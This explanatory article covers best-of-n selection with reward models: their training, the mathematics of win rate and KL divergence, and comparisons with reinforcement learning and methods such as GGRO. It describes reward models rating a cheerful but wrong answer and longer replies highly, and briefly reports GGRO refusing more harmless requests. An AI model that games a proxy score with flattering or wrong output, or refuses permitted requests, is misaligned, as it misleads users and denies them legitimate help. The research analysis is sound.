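# Best-of-n selection with reward models and the values they encode

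## What a reward model is and how best-of-n selection works

Best-of-n selection is a way to improve a language model's output without changing the model. A program samples n responses to the same prompt, scores each one with a second network, and returns the response with the highest score. The second network is usually a reward model, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of responses so that its score predicts which response people would prefer. Typical values of n are 4, 16 or 64, though researchers have used values in the thousands. Once a reward model exists, the method needs no further training, but it takes more computation at each use, since best-of-64 generates 64 responses to return one.

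Best-of-n selection can only return a response the language model produced, and the choice depends only on the reward model's score. So selection improves the output, and the selected responses are also evidence of what the reward model learned to rate highly.

### Drawing the responses

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. *Min-$k$ Sampling* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model, given the words "The capital of France is", assigned a probability of 0.498 to "Paris" and 0.0105 to "one". About half of all draws would therefore continue with something other than "Paris". Every later token depends on the ones before it, so two responses that first differ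 at one word can end up very different.

A setting called the temperature controls how much the responses differ. Each token has a raw value z, and at temperature t its probability is exp(z/t) divided by the sum of exp(z/t) over all tokens (*Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, 2025). A higher t flattens the distribution. In the example above, "Paris" is about 47 times as likely as "one" at temperature 1 but only about twice as likely at temperature 5, where other tokens have nearly all the probability. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so best-of-n is pointless because all n responses are identical. Working systems use temperatures in between. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) chose 0.8 for *WebGPT*, an OpenAI system that browses the web before answering a question, after testing settings with human judges.

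The language model that writes the candidates is the sampling model, and the n responses to one prompt form the pool.

### Training a reward model on pairs

A reward model is built from a language model, called the starting model. Developers add a small linear layer that converts the network's internal state at the last token into a single number, so the model takes a prompt and a response and outputs one score. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues added this layer, with random initial weights, to a model they had already fine-tuned to summarize Reddit posts. Reward models range from about 350 million to 70 billion parameters, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026).

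The training data are comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues paid labelers to look at a post and two summaries of it and to pick the better summary, and they released 64,832 such judgements. To get from choices to scores they used a formula that statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model, after a paper of 1952. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, trace it to the matching of players in games: each player has a hidden strength, and the stronger one wins more often but not always. With responses in place of players and scores r in place of strengths, it reads

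$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{\exp(r_A)}{\exp(r_A)+\exp(r_B)}$$

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r_A) gives 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))), so the probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A's score is one point higher, 88% at two points, and 95% at three.

Training then adjusts the network to fit these probabilities to the labelers' choices. In *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his online book on learning from human feedback, Lambert derives the loss that training minimizes. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the labeler's choice. If the chosen response scores one point above the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point below, the loss is 1.31, and the pair has nearly three times as much effect on the weights. Pairs that the network already ranks correctly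 by a wide margin have almost no effect.

This procedure does not fix the absolute level of the scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt, even a different constant for each prompt, leaves every predicted probability unchanged. A score of 3.1 for an answer about tax and 1.2 for a poem is therefore no evidence that the tax answer is better. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero, but this fixes only the overall average, not the level for any particular post. The levels are undetermined because the comparisons are usually between responses to the same prompt, which the formula itself does not require. In an earlier version of their paper, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), Sun and colleagues argue that comparisons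 across prompts are legitimate and can even yield cleaner labels, since the differences in quality tend to be larger. Best-of-n does not need comparisons across prompts because it only compares responses to the same prompt.

The formula's second assumption, that each response has a single strength, matters more for the question of values. Human preferences shift over time and with the framing of the question, and they have many dimensions. *Lecture 8* of the course that goes with Lambert's book describes these as "squashed into one number" by the training. A curt but accurate answer and a warm but vague one must both be rated on the same scale. Their ratings depend on the trade-off implicit in the labelers' choices and on what the network learned from those choices.

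### One prompt, four replies

With both networks in place, the selection itself is short:

1. Take a prompt and a number n.
2. Draw n responses from the sampling model, each independently of the others.
3. Run the reward model on the prompt together with each response, which gives n scores.
4. Return the response with the highest score and discard the rest.

Best-of-n selection doesn't change the weights of the language model or the reward model. Hugging Face's *Best of N sampling*, the manual page for a widely used implementation, lists a default of n = 4, which is small enough to follow by hand.

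Suppose a user writes: "How long do I boil an egg for a firm yolk? I'm at the stove, so five words at most." The table shows a pool of responses and their scores, all invented.

| | Reply | Score | Correct? | Five words or fewer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ten to twelve minutes. | 0.4 | yes | yes |
| B | Boil it for ten to twelve minutes, then put it in cold water so that it stops cooking. | 1.9 | yes | no |
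| C | Great question! Six minutes at a rolling boil gives you a perfectly firm yolk. Set a timer, and enjoy your breakfast! | 2.3 | no | no |
| D | It depends. | −0.8 | no answer | yes |

Best-of-4 returns C. If the program had stopped after drawing A and B, it would have returned B. Adding ten points to every score, or doubling them all, would not change the selection, because only the order of the scores matters. Stiennon and colleagues list this as one of the method's advantages.

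Selection also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. C leads B by only 0.4 points, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means that the reward model predicts a 60% chance of people choosing C over B. Even so, the user sees C every time these four replies come up.

### Score, true utility and target

C is a bad answer. Six minutes leaves the yolk runny. The example runs together three standards that are easy to treat as one.

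The score is the number the reward model assigns, and C has the highest. True utility is how good a response is by the standard the score stands in for, such as correctness or careful human judgement. B probably has the highest true utility, because it is correct and more useful than the bare figure. The target is what this user specified, which here is at most five words. Only A is both correct and within the limit.

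Real reward models' scores can also differ from true utility. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether their larger reward model scored the edited versions higher. When the edit made the summary shorter, human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time, but the reward model did so only 62.6% of the time, because it favoured length more than people did. For posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice, their smaller reward model usually gave a summary a higher score when "What should I do?" was added to the end, though the larger model mostly did not.

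True utility is also hard to measure. In the same project, the researchers agreed with one another about which summary was better only 73% of the time, so no reward model could have matched all of them. OpenAI acknowledges in a post on the mathematics of best-of-n that human preferences can also fail to measure what people care about. In practice, experimenters choose a standard, such as a known correct answer or the votes of a panel, and treat it as true utility.

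The target belongs to one person, but a reward model trained on many people's judgements applies a single scale to everyone. The model does take in the prompt, so a stated word limit can lower the score of a long reply, but the penalty may not outweigh the other qualities the network learned to rate highly. Even in summarization, as Stiennon and colleagues point out, there is no one right balance between brevity and completeness. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models and found that their scores on contested questions fitted the opinions of some demographic groups consistently better than those of others, and that prompting did not correct this.

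### Other things that can do the scoring

Best-of-n selection works with anything that turns a response into a number, including a fixed rule. For example, Stiennon and colleagues also ran it with ROUGE, a formula that counts how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary.

When answers are either right or wrong, a checker can choose among them. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each problem and returned the one that a "verifier" ranked highest. The verifier was also a network, but its training labels recorded whether a solution reached the correct final answer, not whether people liked it. It could still misjudge a solution. *V-STaR* (2024), which builds on that work, uses the name "best-of-k" for the same procedure. In the egg example, a good checker for boiling times would have returned A or B.

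Reward models trained on preferences are the main subject from here on. A rule or an answer key has no learned tastes to uncover.

### Where the method and its names come from

Using a second model to choose among many candidates is older than large language models. Collins and Koo (2005), in *Discriminative Reranking for Natural Language Parsing*, built on models that Collins introduced in 2000. They trained a second model to reorder the grammatical analyses that a first program proposed for each sentence. The second model could use about 500,000 features of the finished analysis that would have been awkward to build into the first. Accuracy on newspaper text rose from 88.2% to 89.75%, and they expected the method to work in translation, speech recognition and text generation too. Charniak and Johnson (2005), in *Coarse-to-fine n-best parsing and MaxEnt discriminative reranking*, reranked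 lists of the 50 analyses that the first program rated most probable, whereas best-of-n draws its candidates at random from the model.

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), the paper on the chatbot Meena, describes a procedure called "sample-and-rank". Meena generated 20 replies by random sampling, and the procedure kept the one to which Meena itself had assigned the highest probability. These replies scored about ten points higher than single draws on a measure of how sensible and specific they were. The paper left other ways of ranking to future work.

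Stiennon and colleagues supplied one in the same year, a reward model trained on human choices. They were mainly interested in reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's weights to raise the score. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) had already trained reward models for that purpose in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n to test how good a guide each score was. They picked the best of up to 2,048 summaries under ROUGE and under several reward models, then asked people about the winners, and ROUGE did much worse than the reward models.

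WebGPT made the method part of the finished system. Nakano and colleagues trained a reward model on about 16,000 comparisons and had the sampling model attempt each question 4, 16 or 64 times, with separate web searches for each attempt. Judges preferred answers from the largest version, a best-of-64 model, to those written by human demonstrators 56% of the time. Selection also did better than reinforcement learning against the same reward model.

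Nakano and colleagues headed their description "Rejection sampling (best-of-n)", and OpenAI's post gives "reranking" as another synonym. "Rejection sampling" causes confusion because it has two other meanings. In statistics, it means drawing from an easy distribution and keeping only the draws that pass a test, so that they follow a distribution one could not sample directly. Best-of-n has no such test and selects a reply even when every candidate is terrible. In work on language models, the term now often refers to a training method. Lambert's *Rejection Sampling* describes how developers sample responses to many prompts, keep those with the top scores and fine-tune the model on them, whereas best-of-n stops at the selection. Both methods can use the same candidates and scores, but fine-tuning changes the language model, so it gives different answers even with no reward model running.

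## How far selection moves the output: the mathematics

Best-of-n does not change the sampling model's weights, but someone who sees only the selected responses is in effect using a model that produces high-scoring responses more often. How much this model differs from the original depends mostly on n.

### The winner's place in the ranking

For a given prompt, all the responses the sampling model could write can be ranked from lowest to highest score. A response's quantile, u, is the probability that a new draw from the model scores no higher than it does. A response at u = 0.9 scores at least as high as nine draws in ten. If no two draws ever tie, as we assume for now, the quantile of a single draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, because a tenth of all draws land in each tenth of the ranking.

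The winner of a pool has a quantile below t only when all n responses do. Each response falls below t with probability t, independently of the others, so the whole pool does so with probability t^n. The derivative of t^n gives the density of the winner's quantile, which is how thickly the winners cluster at each point of the ranking:

$$f(u) = n\,u^{n-1}$$

The density is also the factor by which selection multiplies a response's ordinary probability. With n = 4, the top response becomes four times as likely as in ordinary sampling, one in the middle becomes half as likely, and one at u = 0.1 becomes 1/250 as likely. Responses below u = 0.63 become less likely. With n = 64, that threshold rises to about 0.94, so only roughly the top 6% of responses become more likely.

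Best-of-n selection multiplies a response's probability by at most n. If the sampling model produces some response once in a million draws, best-of-64 returns it at most 64 times in a million, however high its score. This limits how often selection can return a rare brilliant answer or a rare bad one that the reward model overrates.

The formula contains no scores because best-of-n depends only on ranks, so the density is the same for every prompt and every reward model. Even a network that assigned scores at random would give the same density over its own ranking. So n determines how strongly selection favours highly ranked responses, but the true utility of the result depends on which kinds of response are ranked highly.

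### Win rate and KL divergence

One measure of how far selection moves the output is the win rate, the probability that the selected response outscores a single ordinary draw. If we draw n + 1 responses, apply best-of-n to n of them and compare the selected response with the one left over, the leftover response wins only if it is the best of all n + 1. This happens with probability 1/(n + 1), so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1). The density n·u^(n−1) gives the same answer, because a response at quantile u beats a fraction u of ordinary draws and the average of u under this density is n/(n + 1).

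Best-of-4 wins 80% of these contests when the reward model's scores decide the winner, whether or not people would agree with any of the responses it selects.

The other number is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For best-of-n, it is the average, over the responses that selection returns, of the natural logarithm of the factor by which each one's probability has changed, and it is measured in nats. For comparison, OpenAI's post on the mathematics of best-of-n considers a program that keeps drawing responses until one falls in a chosen set. The KL divergence is then minus the logarithm of that set's probability. If the set is the top tenth of the ranking, the KL divergence is log 10, or about 2.3 nats.

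For best-of-n the factor is n·u^(n−1), and its logarithm is log n + (n − 1) log u. That leaves only the average of log u for the winner. The probability that u is below e^(−s) is e^(−ns), so −log u follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/n. Putting −1/n in place of log u gives

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

| n | Win rate over one draw | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 |
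| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 |
| 1,024 | 99.9% | 5.93 |
| 60,000 | 99.998% | 10.0 |

The win rate can barely rise after n = 64, but the KL divergence keeps growing by close to 1.39 nats each time the pool quadruples. This growth is slow for the computation it takes, which OpenAI regards as the method's main limitation. In OpenAI's work on summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached around 10 nats before true utility began to fall, and best-of-n would need about 60,000 responses per prompt to reach the same divergence.

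### When the same response comes up twice

The derivation assumed that draws never tie. OpenAI's post states this condition for the KL formula as a requirement that no single response have positive probability. Language models never strictly satisfy this condition, because a finite vocabulary allows only finitely many responses of any given length. Many papers nevertheless used the formula as an exact value. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) showed that both the KL formula and n/(n + 1) are only upper bounds.

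Their counterexample is a sampling model with two equally likely replies, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n returns the worse reply only when all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2^n. As n grows, the better reply's probability rises from one half towards 1, so it can at most double, and the KL divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.17 nats at n = 64 and grows without limit. The win rate cannot exceed 75%, because half of the ordinary draws are also the better reply and a tie counts as half a win.

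The general version replaces the smooth density with a difference of two powers. Let F be the probability that a draw scores no higher than response y, and F⁻ the probability that it scores strictly lower. When all responses have different scores, best-of-n returns y with probability

$$q(y) = F^{\,n} - (F^{-})^{\,n}$$

Each response now occupies an interval of the ranking as wide as its own probability. The factor n·u^(n−1) rises across that interval, but the response's probability is multiplied by the factor's average over the interval. This averaging reduces the difference between the old and new distributions, so the KL divergence is smaller than the formula's value.

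How far the true value falls below the formula depends on how often the sampling model repeats itself. Beirami and colleagues prove that the gap is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two draws are identical, or four times the expected number of identical pairs in the pool. For long answers this is negligible. If a pool of 64 contains 0.001 identical pairs on average, the formula is off by at most 0.004 nats. But in a test with Gemma 9B, an open model from Google, the formula was already loose at about n = 20 for prompts with short factual answers, such as "What is the capital of France?"

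The KL divergence can also rise in steps. One constructed example has five possible replies. The highest-scoring one has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other four are equally likely. As n grows, best-of-n soon picks the second-best reply almost every time, and the KL divergence levels off at about log 4, or 1.39 nats. It rises again only when n approaches 10,000 and the rare reply starts to appear among the samples. The old formula gives a smooth curve without these steps.

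As a replacement, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that uses one more piece of information, the probability ε that the sampling model gives to the selected response. A response this common appears in the pool at least once with probability p = 1 − (1 − ε)^n. With K for the old formula's value, log n − (n − 1)/n, the estimate is

$$p\,\log\frac{p}{\varepsilon} + (1-p)\bigl(K + (n-1)\log(1-\varepsilon)\bigr)$$

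The first term treats the selected response as a single block at the top of the ranking, and the second treats everything below it as continuous. The expression reduces to K when ε is tiny. It approaches log(1/ε) when the selected response is almost certain to be in the pool, which is the correct limit for the two replies. At n = 4 with two equally likely replies, the true KL divergence is 0.46 nats, while the old formula gives 0.64 and the estimator gives 0.50.

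The estimator never exceeds the old formula. The conjecture that its average always stays above the true value remains unproven, though tens of thousands of randomly generated cases produced no exception. The estimate can vary a lot from pool to pool when the top responses differ greatly in probability, so experimenters have to average it over many selections.

The correction favours best-of-n, because researchers who plotted win rate against the old formula had overstated how far the method moves the output and so understated the win rate gained per nat. Some newer work has adopted the corrected reading. For example, *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026), a paper on generating molecules, gives the KL divergence of best-of-n as "at most" the old formula.

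### Every smaller n from one pool

Experimenters usually want to know how true utility changes with n, but measuring it requires outside judgement, unlike win rate and KL divergence. The obvious method, running best-of-n many times for each n and averaging the winners' ratings, wastes most of the samples, because each run uses n responses to produce one rating and each new value of n requires fresh runs.

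OpenAI's post describes a better way. Draw N responses once, score them all and sort them from the worst, i = 1, to the best, i = N. Then consider every possible pool of n responses that one could pick out of the N. There are C(N, n) such pools, where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from N. Response i wins a pool when the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 responses below it, which is the case in C(i − 1, n − 1) pools. If U_i is the true utility of response i, the estimate for best-of-n is

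$$\hat{U}_n = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\,U_i$$

The weights add up to 1. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions its average equals the true value for best-of-n.

With N = 4 and n = 2 there are six pairs. The worst response wins none of them, the second-worst wins one, the next wins two and the best wins three, so the weights are 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The four egg replies from the earlier example, ranked D, A, B, C by score, illustrate what the method can show. True utility is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

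| Reply, lowest score first | Correct? | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D: "It depends." | no | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A: the bare figure | yes | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| B: the figure with advice | yes | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0 |
| C: the cheerful six minutes | no | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| **Estimated share correct** | | **1/2** | **1/2** | **1/4** | **0** |

One pool of four responses gives estimates for four values of n, and in this invented example, correct answers become less likely as n increases. A real experiment would average these estimates over many prompts, because those from a single pool are too noisy. The same weights apply to any measurable property of a response, such as its length.

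The method is least reliable when n is close to N. The top response always has a weight of n/N, so it makes up half the weight in a best-of-64 estimate from 128 samples. At n = N, the estimate is just that response's rating. Estimates for neighbouring values of n also share most of their data, so a plotted curve can look smooth even when the estimates are noisy.

### The target of reinforcement learning

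Reinforcement learning pursues a high score through training instead of selection, and developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The training then aims for the distribution that maximizes

$$\text{average score} - \beta \times \mathrm{KL}$$

where β sets how heavy the penalty is. The solution has a simple form, which statisticians call an exponential tilt. Each response keeps its original probability multiplied by exp(score/β), and dividing by the total Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. A small β favours high scores strongly, while a very large one leaves the model nearly unchanged.

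*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves in a few lines that the tilt is the unique maximum of the objective. For any candidate distribution, the objective equals β log Z minus β times the candidate's KL divergence from the tilt. Since β log Z does not depend on the candidate, the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when the candidate is the tilt itself.

Training can fall short of this ideal. In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) fine-tuned a model on preference pairs and obtained about half the improvement the ideal tilt would give at the same KL divergence. This was one small experiment with three runs, and the improvement was measured with another reward model.

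### The best win rate for a given KL divergence

The tilt also shows how efficiently best-of-n uses KL divergence to raise the win rate. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, asked which distribution has the highest win rate over the original model at a fixed KL divergence. Since the win rate is the average quantile, this is the same reinforcement learning problem with the quantile u in place of the score. The best distribution therefore multiplies each response's probability by exp(c·u), where c depends on the allowed KL divergence.

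Best-of-n multiplies by n·u^(n−1) instead. Both factors rise steadily with u and give nearly the same results. The difference is largest at n = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of the time and the optimum at the same KL divergence wins about 67.6%. At n = 4 the figures are 80.0% and roughly 80.4%, and the gap keeps shrinking as n grows. Gui and colleagues call best-of-n "essentially optimal" for this reason.

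The result assumes that scores never tie and that no single response is common, though the error is small when every response has a low probability. The same reward ranks the pool and determines which response wins, so the theorem doesn't cover the preferences of people who disagree with that reward. Win rate also counts a narrow win as much as a large one. Gui and colleagues point out that this makes it the wrong goal when scores have a meaningful scale.

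An alternative to best-of-n is to keep drawing until a response passes a fixed score. Beirami and colleagues show that if a share w of draws passes, this method has a KL divergence of log(1/w) and a win rate of 1 − w/2. At the same KL divergence as best-of-4, 0.64 nats, it wins 73.5% of the time, compared with 80% for best-of-4. With the same computation, an average of four draws, it wins 87.5% of the time, but its KL divergence is 1.39 nats. Best-of-n is therefore the better choice when the aim is to stay close to the original model, and a threshold is better when computation is limited.

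Developers want to leave everything except the intended quality alone, and a low KL divergence from the original model is only a proxy for that. In experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, Gui and colleagues found large differences in response length that the measured KL divergence did not reflect. Models fine-tuned on preference pairs by standard methods nearly doubled their average response length, at win rates comparable to that of a model trained to imitate best-of-n. Best-of-n at least has no penalty to tune and no KL estimate for an optimizer to exploit.

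### How closely best-of-n follows the tilt

Best-of-n reweights outputs by the factor n·u^(n−1), where u is the score's quantile. This factor equals n·exp((n − 1) log u), so it is an exponential tilt by the logarithm of the quantile rather than by the raw score. Whether it resembles the tilt that reinforcement learning aims for depends on how scores relate to quantiles.

Suppose the sampling model writes only the four egg replies, each a quarter of the time. A pool of four can now contain repeats and leave out C, so C no longer wins every time. The table compares best-of-4 with the tilt at β = 1, first with the original scores and then with every score doubled.

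| Reply | Score | Best-of-4 | Tilt | Tilt, scores doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | −0.8 | 0.4% | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| A | 0.4 | 5.9% | 8.0% | 1.5% |
| B | 1.9 | 25.4% | 35.9% | 30.5% |
| C | 2.3 | 68.4% | 53.6% | 67.9% |

Doubling the scores changes the tilt a good deal but doesn't affect best-of-4, which depends only on how the scores rank. If a quirk of the reward model gave C a score of 23, the tilt would return C almost every time, while best-of-4 would still return it 68.4% of the time. Relying on ranks protects against a few wildly wrong scores, but it also discards information when a large gap between scores reflects a real difference.

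Best-of-n and the tilt can coincide exactly. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that, when the whole output counts as one step and scores never tie, this happens only if the scores have a ceiling and the shortfalls below it follow an exponential distribution. If the average shortfall is s, best-of-n equals the tilt with β = s/(n − 1). Nothing in reward model training specifically produces this distribution.

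They also show that best-of-n and the tilt grow alike for long responses, in that the KL divergence between them, divided by the response's length, goes to zero as the length increases. This extends an earlier result, which treated each token as independent of the rest, to cases where each token may depend on the ones just before it. The proof requires the score to be a sum of contributions from neighbouring tokens, whereas a reward model scores the response as a whole. It also requires n to grow exponentially with length. Even at 0.1 nats per token, a 500-token response would need e^50 samples, or about 5 × 10^21.

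The theorem therefore guarantees little for pools of realistic size. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) notes that best-of-n does not necessarily approximate the tilt in such cases, and that a variant called Soft best-of-n, which picks from the pool at random with probability proportional to exp(score/β), comes closer as n grows. The difference may still matter little for some purposes. When *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting, the quality of the results depended on the amount of reward-model training data in the same way.

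The similarity between these methods makes it possible to ask more generally what a nat buys in true utility. For a light exponential tilt, Choi and colleagues derive that the gain is approximately

$$A\sqrt{d} + B\,d$$

where d is the KL divergence. The coefficient A depends on how closely the score tracks human ratings, and B corrects for whether the ratings keep improving among the highest-scoring responses. If scores and ratings have a correlation of 0.5, the leading term predicts that 0.1 nats will raise the average rating by about 0.22 standard deviations. With a correlation of zero it predicts no gain, although the win rate by the reward model's own scores would be as high as ever. Estimated from a small set of rated examples, the two coefficients predicted gains on other examples from summarization, translation and story-writing data better than A alone did. The forecasts cover only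 gentle selection, up to 0.1 nats, and best-of-2 can already reach 0.19.

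## Why best-of-n is a standard baseline for steering models

Researchers often use best-of-n as the comparison when they propose a new way to steer a language model towards higher scores. Some of these new methods train the model, as reinforcement learning does, and others alter the text while the model is writing it. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes best-of-n as a frequent baseline for methods that train the model, and papers on methods that alter the text also use it.

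### What a baseline has to separate

Best-of-n can help developers find out why human judges dislike the responses of a model trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model. The reward model may have given high scores to bad responses, or the training may have gone wrong. Best-of-n uses the same reward model without any training. If judges like the best-of-16 responses, the reward model works at least for gentle selection, and the problem is more likely to be in the training. If judges dislike those responses too, a better training algorithm probably won't help, because either the scores are misleading or the sampling model hardly ever writes a good response.

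Best-of-n also leaves an experimenter few ways to make a mistake, because its only settings are n and the sampling temperature. The value of n alone gives an upper limit on the KL divergence, which for a trained model has to be estimated using samples.

Some theory also supports this choice. Gui and colleagues found best-of-n nearly optimal when the win rate is measured by the same reward model that selects the responses. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measured the win rate by true utility instead. They assume that the reward model and true utility rank most pairs of typical responses from the sampling model the same way. Under this assumption, they prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n achieves the best win rate possible for a method that can only draw and score responses, and that it uses no more samples than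 necessary.

An earlier analysis by Huang and colleagues found best-of-n suboptimal. It measured the reward model's error as the squared difference between its scores and the true ones. Sriraman and Block object that doubling every score changes this error without changing what best-of-n selects. They also point out that a tuned best-of-n mostly beat Huang and colleagues' more complicated rule in practice. Both favorable results for best-of-n depend on choosing n well, because too large an n can make the selected response worse.

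### The WebGPT comparison

WebGPT supplied the best-known early evidence that selection can compete with training. Nakano and colleagues trained a 175-billion-parameter model to copy human demonstrations of web research, then used the same reward model to improve it in two ways, best-of-64 selection and reinforcement learning. Judges preferred the best-of-64 answers to the copying model's answers 68% of the time. They preferred the reinforcement-learned model's answers to the copying model's only 58% of the time.

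These two figures come from separate comparisons against the same opponent. If the Bradley-Terry formula held exactly, they would imply that best-of-64 beats the reinforcement-learned model about 61% of the time.

Nakano and colleagues offered several explanations for the gap between best-of-64 and reinforcement learning, most of which have little to do with selection itself. Best-of-64 used far more computation per question. It also visited many more websites, and the reward model could then compare what the attempts had found. The reward model's training data came mainly from the copying model and from best-of-n selections, so it may have been less likely to overrate that kind of answer. Reinforcement learning also needed tuning, which best-of-n did not, so more tuning might have narrowed the gap.

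Best-of-n applied to the reinforcement-learned model did about as well as best-of-n alone, possibly because training had made the answers more alike, which left less to choose from. A good part of the advantage that reinforcement learning at first seemed to have over copying disappeared when the team tuned the copying model's training length and temperature.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent alternatives often leave the weights unchanged, as best-of-n does, but steer the text during generation. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) proposes one such method, GGRO. The sampling model writes normally until it is uncertain about the next token, which GGRO measures by how evenly the probability is spread over the vocabulary. GGRO then uses the gradient of the reward model's score to estimate which token would raise the score most,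 inserts that token, and lets the sampling model continue to the next uncertain point. GGRO tries up to eight versions of each stretch of text and keeps the one with the highest score.

They tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, sampling from two of Meta's Llama models. They paired the larger one with Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and the smaller one with a weaker 3-billion-parameter reward model.

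| Sampling model | Single response | Best-of-64 | GGRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.1% | 52.5% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.5% | 44.2% | 44.6% |

GGRO's lead of 1.5 points is small, equal to about three of the test's 210 questions. Results for the larger model varied by only about half a point between random seeds, but that spread does not include the error from which questions happened to be in the test. That error alone gives each accuracy a standard error of about 3.4 points, though some of it cancels when both methods answer the same questions.

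The baseline was probably weaker than it could have been. Lin and Zhang fixed n at 64, yet their plot for pools of 2 to 48 responses shows accuracy peaking and then declining as the pool grows. Best-of-n with n set at that peak might have matched GGRO. When they removed the gradient from GGRO, so that it picked the best of several ordinary continuations at each stage, it still scored 52.9%. Most of the improvement over a single response therefore comes from selection.

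The case for GGRO is stronger on running time. It took 367 minutes to answer 100 MMLU-Pro questions, against 1,293 for best-of-64, although it was slower on short conversational replies, at 252 minutes against 201. It also did better on harmful requests where the reply already began "Sure, I can help with that." With the larger model, 26.2% of GGRO's replies were harmful, compared with 34.3% of best-of-64's. Without the gradient, the figure was 38%, so the gradient did help on this test. A model that has already agreed to help probably writes few refusals for the reward model to select. However, GGRO refused more harmless requests, 3.6% against 0.4%.

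*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) also intervenes at only some tokens. In most of its tests, steering about 20% of tokens matched best-of-8 with roughly a quarter of the computation. Papers in this field typically report that a competing method matches the quality of best-of-n with less computation, or somewhat exceeds it, at one chosen n.

AI companies have used selection to report their models' best performance. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, using a learned scoring model and computation equal to 256 independent samples. The scoring model continued to improve results after the gains from majority voting, which returns the most common answer, had levelled off. The released product did not include this feature.

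In its September 2025 announcement of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported scores on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified of 77.2% with single attempts and 82.0% with parallel attempts. For the higher score, it discarded attempts that broke the existing tests and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest, so the 4.8-point gain comes from both the tests and the scoring model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 mentions a ChatGPT setting that uses parallel computation for its thinking model, but parallel computation can include voting as well as scoring. Neither company published enough about any scoring model it used for outsiders to tell whether the model learned from people's preferences or from correct answers.

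### What a pool can reach

The KL divergence grows so slowly with n that strong selection quickly becomes impractical. Reaching 10 nats takes 60,000 responses, or 30 million tokens to produce a single 500-token answer. At small divergences, though, OpenAI found that best-of-n gains more per nat than reinforcement learning.

Best-of-n is also limited by coverage, because it can only select from the responses the model samples. If the model writes a good response once in a thousand draws, a pool of 64 contains one only 6% of the time, and even a perfect reward model cannot select a good response the other 94% of the time. It takes about 3,000 draws to have a 95% chance of getting at least one.

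*The Coverage Principle* (2025) turns this into a guarantee. Take some better model as the standard, and a number M. Coverage is poor to the extent that the better model gives responses that it writes at least M times as often as the sampling model does. Call the share of such responses c. If c is at most one half, and best-of-n selects with the true reward on a scale from 0 to 1, then a pool of

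$$n \ge 2M\log(1/\varepsilon)$$

responses comes within c + ε of the better model's average reward. With M = 10 and both c and ε at 0.05, a pool of 60 is enough to come within 0.10. The required pool grows in proportion to M, so a model that needs to say things a thousand times more often than it does now needs a pool of about 6,000. A companion result shows that good coverage is also necessary. For any pool size, some right-or-wrong task exists on which poor coverage makes best-of-n fall short.

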